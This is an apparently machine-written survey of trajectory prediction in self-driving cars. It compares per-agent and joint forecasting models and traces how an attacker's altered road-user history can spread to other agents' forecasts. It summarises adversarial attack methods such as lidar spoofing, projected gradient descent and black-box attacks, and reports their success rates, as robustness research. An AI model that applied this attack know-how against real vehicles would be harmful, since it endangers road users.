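# Per-agent and joint trajectory prediction in autonomous driving, and how far an attack on one road user spreads

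## What does a trajectory predictor do, and how can one road user attack it?

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. Perception first uses camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses) to detect road users and track them over time. Prediction extends those tracks into the future, and the planner then chooses a path for the car that keeps clear of them. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes these three stages as the typical layout, but papers differ on where prediction belongs. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) counts it as part of perception, while *Safety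 in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the targets at the planning stage. Under any of these classifications, the planner acts on the forecasts, so a wrong forecast can lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

Suppose the ego vehicle, the self-driving car whose prediction model is under study, is about to go straight through an intersection that has no green arrow for left turns. An oncoming car is preparing to turn left across its path, into a side street where a pedestrian stands at the crosswalk. Another car follows close behind the ego vehicle. If the oncoming car turns now, the ego vehicle must brake. If it waits, braking is unnecessary and may cause the following car to hit the ego vehicle from behind. The oncoming driver's choice depends partly on the pedestrian, because drivers usually wait when they see someone step onto the crosswalk.

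Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that situations like this make forecasting one road user at a time insufficient for planning. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use the left turn as their test case, with 1,024 turns that sixteen people drove in a simulator. They took each forecast at the last moment when the ego vehicle could still stop.

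The simplest predictors, constant-velocity models, assume that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* that such models need little computing power but ignore the surroundings and the other road users. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic take both into account, so their forecast for the pedestrian can change, and often should, when the oncoming car swerves.

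### Notation and error measures

An agent is any road user in the scene, whether a car, cyclist or pedestrian. In a scene with N agents, the history Xᵢ of agent i is its last H observed positions. X is the set of all N histories. Yᵢ is the path that agent i then takes over the next T time steps. M is the map, with lanes, crosswalks and traffic lights. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger and colleagues introduced, a model receives about one second of history and must forecast the next eight seconds. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, Zhang and colleagues gave their models two seconds of history and had them forecast the next six.

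One history can lead to several futures, so most models output K alternatives, known as modes, each with a score. The Waymo benchmark sets K at six, and *MotionLM* (2023) describes its two forms. In the first, the model outputs six scored trajectories for each agent, which calls for per-agent prediction, a separate distribution P(Yᵢ | X, M) for every agent. In the second, it outputs six scored pairs of trajectories for two interacting agents, which calls for joint prediction, one distribution P(Y₁, …, Y_N | X, M) over whole scenes. Schumann and colleagues observe that most models are per-agent. Per-agent models, like joint ones, take the histories of all agents (X) as input.

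"The ego vehicle's predictions" usually means the forecasts that the ego vehicle's software makes for other agents. It can also mean forecasts of the ego vehicle itself, which some systems make in the same pass, as Shi and colleagues point out. Such a forecast estimates what the car would probably do, but the planner still determines its actions.

The standard error measures compare a forecast with the path the agent went on to take. For a single mode, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast position ŷₜ and true position yₜ over all steps, (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Suppose that the oncoming car does turn left, that the model had offered two modes for it, and that the forecast has three steps:

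| Mode | Score | Distance from the true path at steps 1, 2 and 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car waits | 0.7 | 1.0 m, 3.0 m, 8.0 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |
| The car turns | 0.3 | 0.5 m, 1.0 m, 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |

minADE is the average error of the best mode, here 1.0 m, and minFDE is the best mode's error at the endpoint, here 1.5 m. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode ends close to the true endpoint. *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper behind another widely used dataset, sets the limit at 2.0 m, so this forecast is not a miss. Waymo's limits depend on the agent's speed.

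The forecast is good by minADE, even though the model scored waiting more than twice as high as turning. Attack studies measure the error in different ways. Zhang and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring mode, which gives an ADE of 4.0 m in the example, while Schumann and colleagues average over all modes, which gives 2.5 m. An attack that only lowered the turning mode's score from 0.3 to 0.01 would leave minADE at 1.0 m, but a planner that weighs modes by their scores would almost stop preparing for the turn.

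With several agents, Ettinger and colleagues compute the joint minADE by averaging the agents' errors within each predicted scene and taking the lowest average. Suppose that in the scene where the car waits, the average error is 4.0 m for the car and 0.4 m for the pedestrian, and that in the scene where it turns, the errors are 1.0 m and 2.0 m. Choosing the best mode for each agent separately gives (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 m. Choosing one scene for both gives either (4.0 + 0.4)/2 = 2.2 m or (1.0 + 2.0)/2 = 1.5 m, so the joint minADE is 1.5 m. For the same set of trajectories, the joint minADE is never lower than the per-agent minADE, so a joint model with a higher reported minADE than a per-agent model is not necessarily less accurate.

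### The threat

An adversarial agent is a road user whose history somebody has altered in order to mislead the ego vehicle's model. In the version that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker drives a car near the ego vehicle along a slightly changed path. By default no position may lie more than 1 m from the original one, which keeps a car of ordinary width inside its lane, and speed and acceleration must stay within the range of the recorded traffic. (Whether a real car could follow such paths is a matter of dispute.)

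Lou and colleagues think such precise driving is hard to carry out, so they falsify the observed track instead. Their adversarial car is parked at the roadside. Objects near it distort the ego vehicle's lidar detections, and its perception system then registers movements that the parked car never made. The attack produced collision rates of up to 63% in tests on nuScenes data and also worked on a real test car. However, they assume the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's perception and prediction software.

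Both versions change the prediction model's input in the same way. The history of the adversarial agent a changes from Xₐ to Xₐ + δ, where δ is the alteration, and every other history stays the same. This changes the forecast for the adversarial agent and may also change the forecasts for others. The spread to any other agent j is the distance between the model's forecasts for j with the original and altered histories.

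A forecast can be correct even when an attack spreads to it. If the oncoming car really creeps forward, the pedestrian may step back, and a forecast that shifts accordingly is correct. The same shift is a mistake if the creeping exists only in the ego vehicle's perception, because the pedestrian then has no reason to react.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and can compute how its output responds to each input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. On the Apolloscape dataset of city driving, Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of attack raised errors by similar amounts. When they fed paths designed against one model to another model, about 90% still increased the error. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer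 well between models trained on similar data. Keeping a model secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker can train a substitute.

An attacker's simplest goal is to increase the predictor's ADE or FDE. Lou and colleagues caution that a large error may not endanger anyone. In one of their trials, the model predicted that a parked car would drive off, but away from the ego vehicle's path. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure how far a prediction shifts to the left, right, front or rear. They assume that a shift of more than half a lane width, about 1.85 m, will probably change how the ego vehicle drives.

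Other attacks try to cause a particular mistake. In a false collision, the model forecasts that the adversarial agent will cross the ego vehicle's path, although the agent will stay clear of it. At the intersection, the oncoming car waits, but the model forecasts a turn, so the ego vehicle brakes with a car behind it. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* mentions that early autonomous vehicles risked being rear-ended in this way because they were too cautious. A hidden collision is the reverse, in which the oncoming car turns but the model forecasts that it will wait.

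Schumann and colleagues propose a new type of attack, the hidden collision, which they consider far more dangerous because the ego vehicle may detect the threat too late to avoid the crash. Zhang and colleagues had reported a similar result in an earlier case study, in which an altered path hid a real lane change and the ego vehicle detected it 2.5 seconds late.

Researchers with white-box access mostly search for bad cases using projected gradient descent, a general method for testing neural networks. It starts from a zero or random alteration δ and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to δ would advance the chosen goal fastest. The method takes a step in that direction, then moves δ to the nearest alteration that respects the limits on position or acceleration. It repeats this process, typically about a hundred times. The search can show that a model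 is vulnerable, but it may miss worse cases within the same limits, so it cannot prove that a model is safe.

### From the first experiment to 2026

Zhang and colleagues say theirs is the first attack on trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles to consider real-world constraints. They tested three models (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) on city-street data from Apolloscape and nuScenes and highway data from NGSIM. They ran Trajectron++ on nuScenes both with and without a map, for ten combinations of model and dataset in total, and used 100 randomly chosen scenes from each dataset. On average, the white-box attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the forecast shifted by more than half a lane.

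The averages cover very different cases. For GRIP++ on NGSIM, the attack raised ADE by about a quarter, from 7.29 m to 9.24 m, but the forecast was already poor. For Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, ADE rose from 1.31 m to 7.11 m. Accuracy on normal traffic did not predict robustness. Trajectron++ was the most accurate model on all three datasets before the attack, but FQA did better on two of them under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's reliance on the last two observed positions, which gives the attacker little input to alter.

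The headline figures are also for a single forecast. A real predictor runs repeatedly as the car drives, so one altered path has to mislead it every time. When the attack had to keep working for three seconds on Apolloscape, it raised ADE by 142%, down from 239%. When the permitted deviation was cut from 1 m to 0.2 m, ADE still rose by 86%.

Later work changed the conditions of the attack more than its outcome. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) built vehicle dynamics into the search and, in simulation, made an autonomous vehicle leave the road or hit other cars. In *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learns only whether a forecast's error exceeds a preset amount. This attack raised the ADE of GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on city data by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. The miss rate of Trajectron++ rose from 3% to 55% on Apolloscape, and from 2% to 24% on nuScenes when the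 model had a map. Attempts to fake a manoeuvre succeeded 41% of the time against the model with a map, compared with 76% to 81% against the models without one.

The factors in *DTP-Attack* partly reflect the attack's design. The search begins with a path that already causes the preset error and then shrinks the alteration, so in four of the five settings the final ADE is only about a metre above the preset value. The two models date from 2019 and 2020, but a newer design is also vulnerable. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025), small changes to selected inputs raised the position error of a predictor built on a large language model by 29%.

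These experiments measure prediction error only for the attacked vehicle. At the intersection, they would measure the error in the forecast for the oncoming car, but not the effect on the forecast for the pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the attack on Apolloscape scenes after deleting half or all of the other road users. The error hardly changed, so they conclude that the attacked vehicle's own path mostly determines its forecast. That experiment tests how much the neighbours' histories affect the attacked vehicle's forecast. They did not measure spread, which is the effect of the attacked vehicle's history on the neighbours' forecasts.

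## How do per-agent and joint predictors differ?

Altering one agent's history can change a neighbour's forecast only if the model connects the two agents. Per-agent and joint models both connect agents when they process past motion, but only joint models also connect the agents' predicted futures.

Papers call the separate distributions P(Yᵢ | X, M) of a per-agent model marginal or independent predictions. The word "independent" can mislead, because each of them still draws on everyone's history. At the intersection, a per-agent forecast for the pedestrian can depend on how the oncoming car has moved so far, so an attack on the car can reach it. It cannot depend on which of its possible futures the car will choose. To get the probability of a whole scene from such a model, one has to multiply:

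P(Y₁ | X, M) × P(Y₂ | X, M) × … × P(Y_N | X, M)

This product is correct only if the agents' futures are independent of each other once all the histories are known.

A joint model outputs P(Y₁, …, Y_N | X, M) directly, usually as K scene modes, each with a trajectory for every agent and a single score. Summing this joint distribution over all other agents' futures gives the per-agent, or marginal, distribution for one agent. Per-agent predictions are not enough to recover the joint distribution because, as *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) points out, they do not show which of one agent's futures goes with which of another's.

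### Two cars and one gap

Suppose that two cars, A and B, approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Only one can pass at a time. A will go first with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, and whichever does not go first waits. An ideal per-agent model forecasts that A goes with probability 0.55 and that B goes with probability 0.45. Both forecasts are correct, but their product is not:

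| Scene | Product of the per-agent forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 | 0.55 |
| B goes, A waits | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 | 0.45 |
| Both go | 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 | 0 |
| Both wait | 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 | 0 |

The product of the per-agent probabilities gives almost half of the total probability to scenes that the example rules out, including about one in four to a head-on conflict. *JFP* (Luo, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar case, in which two cars enter an intersection and each is equally likely to go straight or turn left. Two of the four combinations are infeasible, but the per-agent probabilities cannot show which two.

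The error is larger when the cars' histories don't show which will go first. If A goes first with probability p, multiplying the per-agent forecasts gives a probability of p(1 − p) that both cars go. This is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and drops to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. So if A is already accelerating and B is already braking, a per-agent model that reads both histories will make nearly the same forecast as a joint model.

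### What "joint" can refer to

Researchers use "joint" for several properties that do not always occur together. One is a shared interaction encoder, which combines information from all agents' histories. Another is predicting all agents in one pass of the network, which is faster than running it separately for each agent. A third is a joint distribution over whole scenes, the only one of these properties that lets a model rule out a scene in which two cars both go when one must yield.

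*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020), one of the models in the early attack experiments, has a shared encoder but no joint distribution. It represents the scene as a graph with agents as nodes. A neighbour influences an agent if it is within a set distance, which can be longer for cars than for pedestrians. The network combines the neighbours' states into one "influence" vector, joins that to an encoding of the agent's own history, and then decodes a path for that agent.

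Trajectron++ predicts each agent separately, although the paper writes its target as a distribution over all agents' futures. The training objective is a sum of single-agent terms, and each agent has its own hidden variable, with 25 possible values, for its general behaviour. Nothing in this structure links one agent's choice to another's. The model can also take the ego vehicle's planned path as an input. The forecasts for other agents then depend on that plan, but they remain separate from one another.

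*SIMPL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) forecasts all road users "in a single feed-forward pass". It has the first two properties but lacks the joint distribution. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), who use it as their per-agent baseline in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, describe how it works. SIMPL encodes each agent and each piece of the map in its own coordinate frame. Several attention layers then exchange information between them, taking account of their relative positions, and a small decoder turns each agent's encoding into K scored trajectories. Training picks the best trajectory for each agent separately, so trajectory 3 for car A has no particular connection with trajectory 3 for car B.

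*AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) puts the positions of all agents at all past and future time steps into one long sequence, so that attention can link any agent at one moment directly to any other agent at another moment. The model gives each agent a hidden code for its intention and decodes all the codes together into a prediction of the whole scene, so one agent's code can affect every agent's path. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless scored the model with per-agent ADE and FDE, which don't measure consistency between agents.

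*ADAPT* (Aydemir, Akan and Güney, 2023) describes its method as "jointly predicting the trajectories of all agents in the scene". This shows that the model outputs predictions for all agents together, but not that it assigns probabilities to whole scenes, since the same phrase would fit SIMPL.

Scene Transformer can be trained as either a per-agent or a joint predictor, depending on the loss (the error measure that training minimises). In both cases, its encoder alternates between attention across time steps and attention across agents, and the model outputs trajectories for all agents in one pass.

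| Model | Shared interaction encoder | All agents in one pass | Joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Yes | No, a separate computation for each agent | No |
| SIMPL | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scene Transformer with per-agent loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scene Transformer with joint loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, as K scored scenes |
| AgentFormer | Yes | All agents together, but one time step after another | Yes, through samples |
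| ADAPT | Probably | Yes | Unclear |

An experiment that compares Trajectron++ with AgentFormer therefore changes other things besides the form of the output. Comparing the two versions of Scene Transformer isolates the effect of the output's form much better.

### Recombining per-agent forecasts

The simplest way to produce joint forecasts is to combine the outputs of a trained per-agent model without changing it. The software picks one mode for each agent, multiplies the modes' scores to score the scene, and keeps the K highest-scoring scenes. With K modes for each of N agents, there are K^N combinations. Six modes per agent give 36 combinations for two agents, 7,776 for five and about 60 million for ten.

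Konstantinidis and colleagues use a beam search to avoid listing every combination of modes. The search extends the first agent's six modes with the second agent's six, keeps the best six of the 36 pairs, extends those with the third agent's modes, and so on. Because the scores multiply, it finds the same top six combinations as a full listing would, apart from ties. If six partial scenes score higher than a seventh, they will still score higher after the same modes are added to all seven.

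But a product of scores doesn't measure whether the trajectories fit together. Suppose the software can keep only two scenes for cars A and B. It keeps the one in which A goes first, which scores 0.3025, and one of the two impossible scenes, which scores 0.2475. It discards the scene in which B goes first, which scores 0.2025. Konstantinidis and colleagues mention a more elaborate version by other researchers, in which a trained module selects consistent combinations.

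### Training on whole scenes

Most of these models learn by a winner-takes-all rule. For each recorded scene, training compares the K forecasts with what happened and corrects only the closest one. Per-agent training picks the closest forecast for each agent separately, while joint training picks the closest forecast of the whole scene.

Ngiam and colleagues switch between the two by changing the order of two operations. Suppose a model outputs two scene modes for cars A and B, with these losses:

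| | Loss for A | Loss for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene mode 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Scene mode 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The per-agent loss finds each car's smallest error across the modes and adds these together, giving 1 + 2 = 3. Training therefore improves A's path in mode 1 and B's path in mode 2. The joint loss adds the two cars' errors within each mode and uses the smallest total, which is 6, so training improves both paths in mode 2. Because paths with the same mode number are trained on the same recorded events, they come to form a single scene. A second part of the loss trains the model to give a high score to the scene with the smallest total error.

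Ngiam and colleagues compared per-agent and joint versions of the same architecture on pairs of interacting agents from the Waymo dataset. They built scenes from the per-agent version by recombining its predictions. For vehicles, the joint minADE over eight seconds was 2.04 m for the per-agent version and 1.72 m for the joint version. For pedestrians, it was 1.62 m and 1.38 m, respectively.

On Waymo's per-agent task, which covers up to eight agents per scene, the order was reversed, and the per-agent version was more accurate. Its minADE was 1.17 m for vehicles and 0.59 m for pedestrians, compared with 1.53 m and 0.90 m for the joint version. The joint version's error also grew with the number of agents to predict, while the per-agent version's did not. Ngiam and colleagues attribute this to the joint task being harder, because six predicted scenes have to cover the possible behaviour of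 all agents at once, whereas a per-agent model makes six separate predictions for each agent. They found it encouraging that the joint version stayed competitive without exponentially many scenes, which they think is because interactions rule out most combinations of behaviour in dense traffic.

The joint version's advantage is that its forecasts for different road users are more consistent with each other. Ngiam and colleagues took the highest-scoring forecast from each version and counted how often the predicted vehicles and pedestrians overlapped. The joint version had fewer overlaps throughout. Luo and colleagues later found overlap rates of 0.091 for the per-agent version and 0.046 for the joint version on Waymo's interacting pairs.

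### Graphs of who affects whom

Luo and colleagues' own model, JFP, also starts from per-agent forecasts, but it learns which of them fit together. It works in four steps:

1. A per-agent network called MultiPath++ proposes K trajectories for each agent, with probabilities q.
2. The model connects two agents in a graph if their most likely trajectories come close to each other.
3. For each connected pair, a small network fills a K × K table with a penalty for every combination of their trajectories. A combination that ends in a collision should get a high penalty.
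4. The model adds up the penalties for a whole scene s and converts the total into a probability.

In formulas, the total, or energy, of a scene is

E(s) = Σᵢ −log q(sᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ E_pair(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where the second sum covers only connected pairs, and the probability of the scene is proportional to exp(−E(s)). Without the pair terms this would be the plain product of per-agent probabilities. Computing every scene's energy would again mean K^N combinations, so JFP uses message passing. In each round, every agent's node in the graph sends its neighbours an updated score for each of their K options. Three rounds were enough in practice.

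For cars A and B, a very high penalty on the impossible scenes, "both go" and "both wait", leaves only the two in which one car goes and the other waits. Multiplying the cars' separate probabilities gives 0.3025 for A going first and 0.2025 for B going first, which rescale to about 0.60 and 0.40. This makes A slightly too likely to go first. The pair penalties can also correct that, because JFP trains them on the probability of the whole recorded scene.

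On Waymo's interacting pairs, JFP lowered the overlap rate from 0.064 for MultiPath++ to 0.030, and the joint minADE from 1.00 m to 0.87 m. In a second test, on all agents in the scene, the reduction in overlaps depended on which agents the graph connected. Luo and colleagues compared a graph built from nearby trajectories with a star that connected every other agent only to the ego vehicle. Both reduced overlaps involving the ego vehicle from 0.05 to 0.02. The graph built from nearby trajectories also reduced overlaps among all agents from 0.99 to 0.79, with almost no change in per-agent accuracy, while the star left them at 0.99.

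JFP's connections have no direction. Other models specify which agent influences and which one reacts. In M2I, as Luo and colleagues describe it, one agent of a pair is the influencer and the other the reactor. The model first forecasts the influencer by itself, then forecasts the reactor for each of the influencer's possible futures:

P(Y_A, Y_B | X, M) = P(Y_A | X, M) × P(Y_B | Y_A, X, M)

If A is the influencer, it goes with probability 0.55. B always waits when A goes and always goes when A waits, which gives the joint forecast in the first table. For larger groups, predictors such as FJMP use a directed graph with no loops to record who influences whom. Each agent's forecast then depends on the futures of the agents that point to it.

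The formula holds in either order, because any joint distribution can be split this way. A learned model may still do worse if it picks the wrong influencer, since it must then forecast the reacting car without conditioning on the trajectory that car reacts to.

### Hidden codes and step-by-step generation

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) produces scenes by sampling. It represents what the histories leave undecided, such as who intends to go first, by a set of hidden codes Z = (z₁, …, z_N), one for each agent. The joint distribution is an average over these codes:

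P(Y | X, M) = ∫ P(Y | Z, X, M) P(Z | X, M) dZ

In training, one part of the network receives the recorded futures and infers codes that describe them. Another part, the prior, receives only the histories and the map, and learns to produce similar codes. At prediction time, the software draws K sets of codes from the prior, and the decoder turns each set into one scene. The software can draw more sets if there is time.

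AgentFormer and the CVAE built by Konstantinidis and colleagues both draw each agent's code independently from the prior, given the histories. Cars A and B may therefore both get codes that mean "go first". The decoder receives both codes and may or may not resolve the conflict well. Yuan and colleagues found that AgentFormer is less accurate without joint treatment of the codes. Its per-agent minADE on nuScenes, with five samples, rose from 1.86 m to 1.95 m. They did not report overlaps, so the experiment does not show how often such conflicts remain.

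AgentFormer also generates its scenes step by step, a method called autoregressive rollout:

P(Y | X, M) = ∏ₜ P(y₁ᵗ, …, y_Nᵗ | all positions before t, X, M)

The model forecasts everyone's next position, adds these positions to its input and forecasts the following ones. If A moves into the gap at the first step, B's forecast can take this into account at the second. (AgentFormer applies this procedure separately for each set of codes.)

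MotionLM treats the task as a form of language modelling. According to Konstantinidis and colleagues, its vocabulary consists of small movements instead of words. At every step, it computes a probability for each possible movement and samples from them. Each sampled movement becomes part of the scene, and later movements have to fit it. This requires a series of network runs, whereas SIMPL and Scene Transformer each need only one.

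### Several joint designs on one baseline

Published joint models differ in their encoders, data preparation and training, so a model's higher leaderboard rank may have little to do with how it forms scenes. Konstantinidis and colleagues tried to remove these differences by building joint versions of a common baseline, SIMPL, with recombination, a scene-level loss and a CVAE. All versions had the same layer width and used four interaction layers when forecasting. The data came from Argoverse 2, with five seconds of history and a six-second forecast.

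They also tried two larger decoders with the scene-level loss. One had a separate decoder for each scene mode, so that improving one mode would not disturb the others, and the other added attention between the modes. For the CVAE, they varied β, the weight on the loss term that keeps the prior's codes close to those inferred from the recorded futures. The table gives the joint minADE and minFDE over six scenes, the share of agents whose forecast missed the true endpoint, the share involved in a predicted collision, and the computing time per forecast. For the CVAE, it shows the variants that generated one of the six scenes from the average code.

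| Version of SIMPL | Joint minFDE | Joint minADE | Agents missed | Agents colliding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-agent, recombined | 2.46 m | 0.98 m | 23.9% | 0.94% | 31.6 ms |
| Scene-level loss | 2.52 m | 1.03 m | 26.6% | 0.93% | 16.3 ms |
| Separate decoder per mode | 2.32 m | 0.95 m | 25.6% | 0.91% | 17.1 ms |
| Attention between modes | 2.20 m | 0.90 m | 24.5% | 0.85% | 19.5 ms |
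| CVAE, β = 0.05 | 2.01 m | 0.84 m | 24.1% | 1.53% | 22.7 ms |
| CVAE, β = 0.5 | 2.11 m | 0.88 m | 23.8% | 1.14% | 22.7 ms |

With the scene-level loss alone, SIMPL was less accurate than with simple recombination, which surprised Konstantinidis and colleagues. This seems to contradict the Scene Transformer result, where the same change clearly reduced the joint error. The decoders may explain the difference. Scene Transformer continues to exchange information between agents after it splits the forecast into separate futures, so it can coordinate the agents within each future. SIMPL's original decoder handles each agent alone after the split. This explanation is a guess, since the datasets and the number of agents also differ, but Konstantinidis and colleagues also conclude that a new loss needs a new architecture.

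The CVAE with the smaller β had the lowest position errors, with a joint minFDE 18.1% below the recombined baseline's, but it also had the most collisions. Konstantinidis and colleagues think the independently drawn codes sometimes form unrealistic combinations, such as when both codes mean "go first". They suggest using a single code for the whole scene in future work.

The recombined per-agent forecasts collided hardly more often than the joint ones, but the metrics in the table assess only the forecast scene closest to what happened. If car A went first in reality, a scene in which both cars go will usually be further from what happened than one in which car B waits, so its collision will not count. Ngiam and colleagues instead measured overlaps in the highest-scoring scene, without reference to the recorded future, and the joint model did much better. Their test seems more relevant to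 a planner, which has to choose before it knows the outcome.

Konstantinidis and colleagues judged diversity from examples, not with a numerical score. In their main example, one car must give way to another. The version with attention between modes produced one scene in which both cars suddenly drove backwards and another in which they stopped abruptly. None of its six scenes included the left turn that the waiting car actually made. In the scenes from the CVAE with β = 0.05, that car always gave way, then turned left in some and went straight in others. With β = 0.5, the scenes were plausible but nearly identical.

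They attribute the implausible scenes to winner-takes-all training, which corrects only the predicted scene closest to what actually happened. This explanation is reasonable because the training does work this way, but a handful of examples cannot show how common such scenes are.

Recombination was the slowest method, even with beam search, and each additional agent added about 0.7 ms. The versions with a scene-level loss took nearly the same time regardless of the number of agents. Each additional agent added about 0.2 ms to the CVAE's time, because its decoder has to process the whole scene once for each sample. All the methods were fast enough to use in a moving car.

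This is the best available comparison of ways to form joint forecasts, but it is not perfectly controlled. Some decoders have more parameters than others, and the CVAE trained for 80 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the others, because it was still improving.

### Combining forecasts inside the network

*SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) also builds scenes from per-agent forecasts, but combines the forecasts before the trajectories are final. It first makes a per-agent forecast for each relevant road user. For each possible future of each agent, it keeps the internal vector that the decoder would turn into a trajectory, and adds the agent's position in the scene.

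An interaction block then applies attention across agents, so that the futures of A and B can adjust to each other, and across the modes of each agent, to compare that agent's alternatives. The block outputs K sets of vectors, and the decoder turns each set into one scene. Recombination can only choose from existing trajectories, but the interaction block can change them. For example, it can delay one of two cars that would otherwise meet in the gap.

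On the multi-agent test of Argoverse 2, SHARP had a joint minFDE of 1.15 m and missed 15% of agents. The next best model in the comparison, DeMo, had 1.24 m and 16%, and FJMP had 1.89 m and 23%. SHARP took 30 ms per scene on average. The best SIMPL version had a joint minFDE of 2.01 m, which is 0.86 m higher than SHARP's, and no two SIMPL versions differed by that much.

These models differ in many ways besides how they form scenes. SHARP, for example, processes the recording in short windows and carries its encoding of the scene from one to the next. We therefore cannot tell from the ranking how much of the improvement comes from the interaction block. Prutsch and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining accurate per-agent forecasts with a small joint module. In this design, the network passes information between agents twice, first when it encodes their histories and again when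 it combines their possible futures.

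## By which routes can a change in one agent's history reach other forecasts?

An altered history can reach other agents' forecasts by up to four routes. The first is the interaction encoder, which most per-agent and joint models have. The others are hidden codes that link agents, scores for whole scenes, and predicted futures passed from one agent to another. The hidden codes and scene scores are typical of joint models, but some per-agent models also pass predicted futures between agents.

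### Through the interaction encoder

In an attention layer, the network computes a new vector for each agent j as a weighted sum of vectors from all agents:

hⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ vᵢ

The vector vᵢ describes agent i, and the weights wⱼᵢ add up to 1. Altering the history of the adversarial agent a changes vₐ and can also change the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversarial car has a weight of 0.2 in the forecast for a pedestrian and another car has a weight of 0.8. If the alteration raises the first weight to 0.5, the second falls to 0.5, so the other car has less influence on the forecast even though its own history is unchanged.

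SIMPL's layers also use the geometry of each pair of agents. According to Konstantinidis and colleagues, the network uses the two agents' last observed positions to compute the distance between them, the direction from one to the other and the difference in heading. An attack that moves the adversarial agent's last position therefore changes that agent's relation to every other agent. An attack on earlier positions acts mainly through the agent's own vector.

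Scene Transformer instead puts all agents in one coordinate system. Ngiam and colleagues centre it on the ego vehicle for the Waymo data and on the agent to be predicted for the older Argoverse data. If an attacker altered the last position of the agent at the centre, the coordinates of everything else would shift, but no other road user can cause this when the ego vehicle is at the centre.

Ettinger and colleagues tested a baseline network that encoded each agent's own history, with and without an interaction encoder, a graph that connected the agents. In versions that also had map and traffic-light data, the interaction encoder lowered the minADE over eight seconds from 1.52 m to 1.34 m for vehicles, but only from 0.65 m to 0.63 m for pedestrians. Removing it would stop changes in one agent's history from reaching other forecasts by this route, but would make vehicle forecasts less accurate.

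They also turned their simplest baseline, which had no such graph, into a joint model by joining the vectors of two interacting agents. This lowered the joint minADE for vehicles from 4.16 m to 3.81 m and created the only path from one agent's history to the other's forecast. An attack would spread further in the joint version only because the per-agent version had no link between agents. A fair comparison of the two designs needs the same interaction encoder in both.

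Cao and colleagues write that road users whom the attacker does not control are affected "only through the interaction model". This is correct if "interaction model" covers every part of the network that connects agents, including the parts after the encoder.

### Through hidden codes

The CVAE version of SIMPL draws one hidden code for each agent. Two interaction layers process the histories first, so each code contains information about the whole scene, as Konstantinidis and colleagues point out. The network computes a mean and a variance for each code, and altering car A's history can change all of these values. The decoder then mixes the codes and encoded histories in two more interaction layers. A change in A's history can therefore reach the forecast for car B through B's code, A's code, or the encoded histories.

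Other joint models use one hidden variable to describe the whole scene. According to Luo and colleagues, the MFP model uses discrete hidden variables for the different modes of the joint future. In the example of two cars and one gap, such a variable could have two values, "A first" and "B first". An attack that made "B first" more likely would change both cars' forecasts.

Random sampling makes it harder to measure how far an attack spreads in these models. If the software draws new codes after the history is altered, the forecasts will differ even if the attack has no effect. An experiment has to use the same random numbers for both histories, or draw enough samples to compare the two distributions.

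### Through scene scores

In many joint models, changing a scene mode's score affects the forecast for every agent in the scene, even if the predicted trajectories stay the same. Scene Transformer adds an artificial agent to help compute its scores, and this agent's features start as the average over all real agents. In the joint version, the artificial agent supplies the score for each scene mode. The per-agent version scores each agent's trajectories from a summary of that agent.

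In JFP, an attack can also alter the graph, because a small shift in A's most likely trajectory can add or remove a connection to B.

Recombined per-agent forecasts have a weaker form of this link, because the software keeps only the K best scenes. Suppose that A goes with probability 0.6, B waits with probability 0.7, and the software keeps two of the four combinations. The best two score 0.42 and 0.28, and B waits in both. An attack then raises A's probability of going to 0.9 and leaves B's scores alone. The best two combinations now score 0.63 and 0.27, and B goes in the one that scores 0.27. After rescaling, B's probability of waiting has dropped from 1 to 0.7, although the network's own forecast for B is the same as before. (In this case the attack happens to restore the correct value.)

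### From one predicted future to another

AgentFormer and MotionLM predict trajectories autoregressively, so a change in A's predicted position at one step can alter B's predicted position at the next. This can also happen in PRECOG, an earlier model in which each agent's next step depends on the current and past steps of all the others, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

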